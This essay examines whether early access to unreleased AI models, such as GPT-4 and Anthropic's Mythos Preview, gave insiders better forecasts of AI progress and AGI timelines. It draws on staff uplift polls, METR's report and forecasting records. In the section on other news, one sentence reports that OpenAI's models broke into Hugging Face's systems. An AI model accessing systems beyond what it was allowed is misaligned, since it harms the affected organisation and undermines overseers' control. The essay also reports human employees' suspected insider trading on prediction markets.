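Bill Gates had an unusually good early view of GPT-4 for someone outside OpenAI. In mid-2022 he challenged the company to train a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam, which he expected to take two or three years. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to him that September, the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. A week after the launch, Gates wrote that he had seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. But in the same essay he wrote that the recent breakthroughs had not brought "strong" AI substantially closer, and that AGI could be a decade or a century away.

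In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Microsoft's researchers made the bolder claim that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. This claim was mostly about what "AGI" means. They also found that GPT-4 was poor at planning ahead and suspected that fixing this might take more than predicting the next word, which is a reason to expect longer timelines.

Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 for about two months. He became worried that OpenAI's ability to control its models was falling behind their capabilities, and he took his concerns to an OpenAI board member. His conclusion was about safety, not when AGI would arrive. None of these early users seems to have published a dated forecast both before and after seeing GPT-4, so nobody can measure how far their timelines moved.

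The public's forecasts did move. Metaculus, a site that pools volunteers' forecasts, had a question about when someone would announce a general AI system. The system had to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. The median answer fell from around 2040 in late 2022 to the early 2030s by mid-2023.

ChatGPT came out in between, so it's hard to say how much of this was due to GPT-4. ChatGPT drew far more attention to AI and probably brought new people to the question, so the median may have moved partly because different people were answering. Its capabilities alone should have changed few forecasts, because developers could already use models that were nearly as good. Metaculus forecasts had also moved a long way without GPT-4. The median on an easier AGI question fell by roughly a decade in spring 2022, after Google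 and DeepMind published their PaLM and Gato results.

If GPT-4 caused the whole shift of 2022–23, an OpenAI employee who saw it in August 2022 and reacted as the crowd later did would have shortened their timeline by about eight years, half a year before everyone else. This is a generous upper limit on what early access taught people about timelines, and Gates's reaction suggests that some of them learned much less.

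### How big was the Mythos jump?

Mythos Preview is a better test because some forecasters published estimates shortly before and after Anthropic revealed it. Anthropic's staff had the model for six weeks before outsiders saw the test results.

To measure how far the model had jumped, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. It then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its own best models, one for the earlier period and one for the later, and compared the slopes. Anthropic reported that the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the second line started. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the jump, gives the figures for both ends of that range:

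| Second line starts at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The claim in the essay's title comes from the second row. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two months before it announced Mythos Preview, and two months at 4.28 times the old pace equals about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. However, the scores read off Anthropic's chart are about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, and an eight-point gain used to take Anthropic about six months. The essay's only explanation for the mismatch is that the chart readings may be inaccurate.

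Both figures describe the distance between two models better than they describe a pace of progress. The steeper line depends almost entirely on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and therefore on when Anthropic chose to announce them. If Anthropic had published the results on the day staff got Mythos Preview, 19 days after releasing Opus 4.6, the same eight points would have looked like six months of progress in those 19 days.

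The size of the jump is also uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left wide error bars on its score. Anthropic acknowledged that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score. The company may also train its models more towards its own benchmarks than towards public ones. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted the score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result, but he used Claude to do this, and at least one of the other scores on his chart doesn't match the public figure.

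The most important objection for timelines is that the jump may have been a one-off. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. Leaked material described Mythos as part of a new tier of models larger than Opus, so much of the gain may have come from its size. Anthropic attributed the gain to advances by its human researchers but kept the details secret.

If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, it put Anthropic four to seven months ahead of schedule, and forecast dates should have moved earlier by about that much. If Anthropic had instead switched permanently to even the less steep of the two faster trend lines, a milestone five years away at the old pace would have been only 2.7 years away. Outsiders couldn't tell from a single model which was true, and Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the trend would continue. The essay considers a one-off jump more likely,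 but still gives roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all AI research before 2028.

### A poll of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The geometric mean of their answers, which gives very large answers less weight than an ordinary average does, was about 4x. Only staff could have supplied this information, and it bears more directly on the Automated Coder than a benchmark score does.

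The survey was an informal Slack poll with 130 voluntary responses. Respondents saw an example that used 1.25x, then chose from fixed options about their core projects. Anthropic later warned that quick answers to such a question wouldn't give reliable figures, partly because staff now do different kinds of work than they did with weaker models.

Anthropic asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that even these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the employees, as happened with the previous model.

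Staff also overestimated the model in its first weeks of internal use. Several claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had only carried out a person's plan reliably. An employee who shortened their timelines in March because of these claims would probably have shortened them too much, while an outsider who waited for the system card would have avoided the mistake.

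### Greenblatt's reply

In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much his forecasts would change if the 4x were true. He took it to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI tools or with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. If he came to believe that, his median for an Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research would fall from five years away to about 2.5. Almost all of this change would come from learning that models were already further along than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

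He didn't believe it. He guessed about 1.55x, and he thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would also guess closer to 1.5x than 4x.

The poll number could be so high because "productivity" has several meanings. If staff had to repeat last week's tasks without AI, they might well take four times as long. But they chose many of those tasks because AI made them easy, and without AI they would have spent the week on something else. Making every employee four times as fast is also worth much more than employing four times as many people, since a larger team needs more coordination. Staff who answered quickly may have had any of these comparisons in mind.

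Greenblatt also worked out how much a given speed-up in labour would speed up AI progress. He assumes that about a third of progress comes from bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The other two-thirds comes from research, which needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If staff work L times as fast and have the same computing power:

speed of progress = ⅓ + ⅔ × L^0.55

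A true 4x would make progress about 75% faster. His guess of 1.55x would make it about 18% faster, which is within the 15 to 20% speed-up that Dario Amodei estimated in February for the models before Mythos.

The exponent of 0.55 is itself a guess, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent on labour | Speed of progress if staff are 4x as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
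|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7x |

Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly 40x, which is far more than any row in the table. Either Anthropic thinks labour matters much less than Greenblatt does, or it didn't interpret its poll as a fourfold speed-up of all work. Greenblatt would find the second explanation reasonable, but he wanted Anthropic to say so clearly.

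So Anthropic could have found out something that might have moved a well-informed outsider's median by 2.7 years, but it had collected only a quick poll that neither the company nor Greenblatt took literally. Anthropic staff in April 2026 had a better chance than outsiders of estimating the true figure, but they still didn't know it.

### The AI Futures Project before and after Mythos

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts on 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and again on 16 August. These are the medians for the Automated Coder:

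| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The bigger move came before the announcement, when each median shifted earlier by roughly a year and a half. The AI Futures Project based that update mostly on public evidence. METR had revised its time horizons and tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and the forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had also reached $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

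The forecasters gave a little weight to insiders' opinions. Some company researchers they respect kept predicting automated AI research sooner than the project did, and had become more insistent about it, but the forecasters noted that many other researchers had longer timelines. They reasoned that if nobody inside the companies expected the Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people do expect it must count slightly in its favour.

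By August, the forecasters had seen Mythos Preview's results, the staff poll and the public release of Fable 5. They wrote in their summary that their timelines "haven't changed much", though their medians were about half a year earlier than in April. A one-off jump of Mythos's size would justify a shift close to that, so they don't seem to have concluded that the pace of progress had changed permanently.

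The AI Futures Project did use the poll in its model. Anthropic had asked 30 of its heaviest Claude Code users a similar question in September 2025, and their median answer for Sonnet 4.5 was 1.25x. If uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, the extra productivity (uplift minus one) doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend.

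Kokotajlo then discounted the staff's answers heavily. He put the current uplift at 2x and the doubling time at five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the doubling time was longer than the surveys suggested. If he had used 4x and 3.5 months and kept his target of 20x for the Automated Coder, the milestone would have fallen in January 2027, about nine months after the poll. His median was ten months later.

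He argued, reasonably, that even if staff exaggerate, as they probably do, their answers can still show how fast uplift is rising, provided the exaggeration isn't growing. But the two surveys covered different groups and used different kinds of average, so part of the rise from 1.25x to 4x may not be real.

### METR's report in November

Forecasts moved much further in November, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. This time outsiders learned how AI was affecting the company's research, rather than learning about one new model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the project, studied performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

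Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days later. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now they all expected one in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest reason.

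They gave no new median for the Automated Coder in their summary, but a company that prefers AI to the best human researchers has presumably automated its coding too. Lifland's median must therefore have moved from January 2030 to 2027 or earlier, a change of at least two years in under three months. That is about four times as large as his change after Mythos.

Several methods pointed to similar dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

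| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The latest date in the table came from the staff's own reports, even though the forecasters suspected those reports were too optimistic. The forecasters didn't know why their model had failed to predict such a fast pace, and couldn't reach strong conclusions about it. That is a reason for caution about the earliest date, which comes from the same model.

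Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't worked on the report or seen the redacted parts, reacted even more strongly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She reasoned that bigger training runs account for some of the progress, so if AI doubles the overall pace, it must speed up software research by two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so she squared that figure to get a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She then raised it to about 10 because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. By then, Anthropic's staff were reporting a speed-up of about 12 times.

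Greenblatt's formula, which ignores the growing difficulty of finding improvements, suggests that the staff's April estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project's calculations use an AI speed-up in overall progress of 1.2 times for May and 1.7 times for November, which the formula turns into labour speed-ups of 1.6x and 3.7x. By this measure, the staff's answers of 4x and 12x were about 2.5 and 3.3 times too high, though the staff were right that the speed-up was rising fast. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x was almost exactly right for the spring, but he didn't expect the later increase. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

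### Had insiders already said so?

Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's findings and changed his views only slightly. In his opinion, people with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short, and outsiders should have expected the evidence to support this. He thinks anyone who made a major update in November had made a mistake earlier.

This is one of the better arguments for deferring to insiders, and some evidence supports it. In the system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. It had also told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace. An outsider who believed these statements would have learned less from METR's report.

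But some insiders have predicted imminent breakthroughs for years, including years when none came, so outsiders couldn't easily tell that this time was different. Mowshowitz is also judging the insiders on one occasion when the evidence supported them. METR's own team, which had better access than most outsiders, hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, but its public and private estimates of the speed-up were surprisingly close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold, and its private central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading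 indicator implied 1.97.

People who had read the private version had the estimate two to three months early, but an outsider who read the public version carefully could have guessed that the speed-up was between 1x and 2x. METR's report mattered a lot because an independent group had looked at the evidence and agreed. Before that, outsiders had to decide how far to trust Anthropic, which benefits from looking fast. Anthropic's staff had less of this problem because they could check the claim against their own work or ask the people who had measured the speed-up.

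They could also see models that the public couldn't. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that argument much harder to maintain. These few extra data points helped to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace, a question the Mythos results had left open in April.

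### Other news, leaks and changes of method

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single piece of news. Between the April and August forecasts, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. GPT-6 Astra, the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers followed between August and November. Lifland and colleagues wrote that many factors besides METR's report had influenced them, but they didn't estimate how much each contributed.

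The mathematics probably contributed little, since none of the methods in their November summary uses it. When a reader asked whether Astra had affected the August forecast, a member of the project replied that it probably hadn't, because their model already includes a stronger AI every few months. Forecasters who already expect an advance shouldn't change their forecast when it arrives, so an unchanged median doesn't prove that early access to a model like Astra was useless to everyone. It might have been more useful to someone who hadn't expected the advance.

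Mythos's existence leaked on 26 March, a week before the April update. The AI Futures Project didn't list Mythos among its reasons for that update, but reading about it may have made the forecasters less inclined to expect slow progress. The April figures could therefore already include part of the reaction to Mythos, in which case the change from April to August would understate that reaction.

Changes of method could have the opposite effect. From August, the project forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some forecasters had already assumed this, but for any who hadn't, the new definition made the dates earlier without any new evidence. The project also stopped relying mainly on time horizons and gave the most weight to coding uplift. Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue led to much the same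 date, which made him slightly more confident. However, he had chosen the inputs for all three methods himself, and the project admitted that the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

This record also covers very few forecasters, and they influence each other. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft, and Kokotajlo bases some of his numbers partly on what Lifland and Greenblatt think. They also all took short timelines seriously before 2026. People who expect AGI in the 2040s rarely publish a dated median forecast every few months, so it's not clear whether METR's report changed their forecasts.

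## Forecasting records of people with and without early access

If early access improves forecasts, people who have it should be right more often than people who don't. So far, the record of people with early access is very good for events a few weeks away and mixed for events up to two years away, but nobody can score their forecasts of AGI yet.

### Bets on release dates

On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price is roughly the probability traders give the event. Early in 2026, OpenAI told staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information on these sites, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't reveal the trades. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions taken by 60 accounts since March 2023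 as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet $309,486 on the right outcome.

People placed similar bets on the release of GPT-5.2. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported that several accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

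Unusual Whales looked for signs such as new accounts and large stakes, which don't prove that OpenAI employees placed the bets. The evidence also doesn't give a success rate, because reporters mostly notice such accounts when they win.

The advantage could also be small. One new account bet $40,000 that OpenAI would launch the browser by the end of October and made $7,000, according to Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business*. The owner therefore paid about 85 cents per contract, so the public already considered the launch about 85% likely. Trades like this also reveal information to the public, because anyone can see the price. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that prediction markets have courted insiders because their bets act as a "signal".

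In the largest case, which did not involve AI models, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud and money laundering in May 2026. They allege that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets Fortune (2026) described were on who would top Google's list of the year's most searched people. If the allegations are true, he could look up the answers in an internal tool.

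An employee who bets on a release date is doing something similar, since the company sets the date. Winning such a bet takes access but little forecasting skill, so these trades are weak evidence about anyone's judgement of AGI.

### Forecasts for the next year or two

Sam Altman made one of the better insider forecasts. In February 2025 he said that an internal OpenAI model ranked about 50th in the world at competitive programming, and that OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. That September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the university world finals, where the best human team solved 11. His forecast was close to right, although the finals are separate from the ranking he meant. But OpenAI had already published a rank of 175th for o3, so an outsider could have extended almost the same trend with one fewer data point.

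Dario Amodei's best-known forecast did worse. In March 2025 he said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "3 to 6 months", or by September at the latest. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked this as false at six months and argued that the number of lines of code isn't a relevant measure anyway.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He was clearly wrong about the software industry as a whole, but it is less clear whether he was wrong about Anthropic. He said in October 2025 that the forecast had come true inside the company, which would make it about a month late. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. A company has to be more careful in a filing than its chief executive does in conversation, but Anthropic didn't state in the filing when it first passed 90%.

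Early access should have helped here, because three to six months is about as far ahead as staff can see. Amodei presumably knew what Anthropic's next models could do. He may have misjudged how quickly programmers elsewhere would hand their work over to AI, which a company can't learn by testing its own model.

Taylor's collection includes forecasts by other insiders. Aidan McLaughlin, who joined OpenAI around the time of his forecast, gave a 60% chance that one of its reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic expected models to work by themselves for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

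| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | OpenAI might be first in competitive programming by the end of 2025 | roughly right |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of the code by September 2025 | wrong for the industry, perhaps slightly late for Anthropic |
| McLaughlin | 60% chance of a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| Schrittwieser | Eight-hour tasks by mid-2026 | right at 50% reliability, but not at 80% on METR's results for Mythos Preview |
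| OpenAI | "very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones in 2028 and beyond | far too cautious |

OpenAI published its cautious forecast in 2025, within a year of solving the Navier–Stokes problem. McLaughlin had been too optimistic about the same kind of event, so people at the same company can be too cautious or too optimistic. Schrittwieser made his forecast mostly by extending METR's public trend, which any outsider could have done.

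Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 in all, by insiders and outsiders. The only correct one was Gary Marcus's forecast that AI would fail most of a list of hard tasks. One other was partly correct, and most of the rest overestimated AI. But Taylor chose the predictions for convenience and notes that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so the results aren't a fair measure of either group's accuracy.

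### Surprises that early access didn't prevent

OpenAI's staff knew what ChatGPT's model could do well before they launched it, and they already had GPT-4, which was better, but they didn't foresee how the public would react. According to The Atlantic, some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users in five days. Buck was surprised too, although he had already talked to similar chatbots.

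DeepSeek-V3 surprised people at American AI companies because a rival had built it. They couldn't learn from their own unreleased models how efficiently a Chinese company was training. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the trend in costs. He may be right, but he made the argument after seeing the model.

Staff can misjudge their own company's research as well, as Alexander Wei did when he doubted OpenAI's chances of olympiad gold.

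### Kokotajlo before, during and after OpenAI

The most famous accurate forecast by an outsider is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021, a year before OpenAI hired him. It tells the story of AI year by year, starting more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years and lists three errors:

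- The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024.
- AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025.
- The expected rise in AI-generated propaganda didn't happen.

The first two events came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. Scott Alexander, who graded the forecast, was by then volunteering on Kokotajlo's next project, so he wasn't neutral. People also remember this essay because it turned out well, and they have forgotten many other forecasts from 2021. Still, it shows that someone could forecast several years of AI progress quite well without seeing any unreleased model.

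Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI doesn't seem to have given him a stable date. In Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that work on the AI 2027 scenario began in early 2024, when Kokotajlo was still at OpenAI and his median for something like AGI was about 2027. By the time the scenario was published in April 2025, after he had left, his median was 2028. His later forecasts, which were for the Automated Coder, moved out to late 2029 and then back to late 2027 by August 2026. If 2027 turns out to be right, he will have had the right date while at OpenAI, dropped it, and returned to it using mostly public evidence.

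### What seeing o3 did for forecasters

A survey about AI in 2025 gives the best measurement of how much a single new model can improve a short-range forecast. AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, collected forecasts from 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared them with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
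| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey didn't separate company staff from other people, but OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Seeing o3's scores therefore cut the error by about two-thirds, though people overreacted. OpenAI's staff could have made the same improvement before the announcement, as soon as they saw the scores.

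The ranking supports the same conclusion. Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 forecasters and eighth of the 138 who answered before o3. So 8 of those 138 made the top 41 (6%), compared with 33 of the 275 who answered later (12%). Knowing about o3 may have doubled a person's chance of a high rank, though the difference is barely statistically significant. The later group also had more time to see other news.

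A more accurate starting figure would have removed only 40% of the error in the median revenue forecast. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and staff could have known their own company's share of it. If the median forecaster had applied the same growth rate to the true figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from revenue growing faster than almost anyone expected.

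Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence of who is right on timelines. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, where higher is better, and people who expected it later averaged +0.059. A difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Someone can predict next year's scores correctly and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence of how close AGI is.

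### Panels that include company staff

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest studies comparing different kinds of forecaster. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast risks to humanity, and 38 of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts were about as accurate overall as superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The experts were closer on that question, but many of them had never worked at an AI company.

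The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys experts, including technical staff at frontier companies. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that industry professionals' forecasts didn't differ systematically from those of the panel's economists, computer scientists and policy experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying.

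If early access were the main cause of short timelines, AI company staff on the panel should have short timelines too, like their bosses. They may, but their forecasts could be hidden among those of a larger group of industry professionals who have no access to frontier models. Leaders may also give shorter timelines partly because they speak in public, with investors listening, while panellists fill in a survey.

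The leaders' optimism looks better now than it did in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and it happened within a year. In spring 2026, experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. METR put Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anthropic's staff had been using that model since February, but the panel could have read its system card before answering. On that question, outsiders seem to have erred more because they overlooked or doubted the available evidence than because they lacked access to the model.

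The same experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That is more than 20 years later than the companies' own forecasts, and results from 2026 can't show which is right.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) comes closest to comparing people with and without early access, because it treats AI company employees as a separate group. It surveyed 560 people: 401 members of the general public, 69 economists, 38 forecasters with very accurate records, and 52 AI experts from industry and policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The 52 experts include policy researchers, so fewer than 52 work at AI companies. The survey closed only weeks before the paper came out, so the paper can compare the groups' forecasts but not yet their accuracy.

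### Selection, money and silence

Even if company staff had a better forecasting record, it would be hard to credit their early access, because people choose where to work partly based on what they already believe. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that the choice of conference had a significant effect on every forecast. People at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain, though they had seen no secret models that the others hadn't. Choosing an employer probably sorts people by belief more strongly than choosing a conference does.

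Money is another possible explanation, since many staff own shares that are worth more if AI advances quickly. But it can't explain everyone's timelines. Kokotajlo's stayed short after he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares by refusing.

Staff also make few forecasts that anyone can score. Astral Codex Ten notes that OpenAI limited what Kokotajlo could say publicly while he worked there, and the sequel he had promised to his 2021 essay never appeared. A good forecaster therefore stopped publishing once he had access. Company rules also forbid the bets that would best test inside knowledge. Most of the remaining forecasts are remarks in interviews, often without a probability. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI "may" write essentially all code within a year, a claim that no outcome could prove wrong.

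Outsiders' forecasts are much better documented than insiders'. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Metaculus has reported a Brier score of 0.207 on AI questions. This score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Neither record can be compared with insiders', because no frontier company appears to publish a forecasting record.

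### A study that would isolate access

No published study separates the effect of early access from the effects of selection and incentives. A good study would recruit forecasters from outside the companies, record their probabilities, and then give a random half access to an unreleased model and its test results. Both groups would forecast again before the public release, with their answers sealed to protect the company's secrets. The questions should include the next benchmark scores, coding uplift a year later, and the date of the Automated Coder.

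In the AI Digest survey, the two timeline groups differed by 0.073 points, and the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085. Reliably detecting a true difference that small would take roughly ten times as many people, or more than 4,000. Surveying the same people before and after they get access would require far fewer participants, because each person's later answers could be compared with their earlier ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar case for repeated surveys, which may help separate real changes in people's views from noise.

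A small comparison of forecasters with and without early access could start now. Six METR researchers received employee-like access at Anthropic in October 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). They and colleagues without access could record their timelines every month. Six people are too few for a firm result, and METR didn't pick them at random, but they came from outside Anthropic and don't own its shares.

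Researchers could learn something from the long-range answers before AGI arrives. If access provides real information, outsiders' dates should tend to move towards the insiders' earlier dates once a model becomes public. Testing this with Mythos Preview would have meant asking both groups for their dates in late February, after staff got the model, and asking the outsiders again after 7 April.
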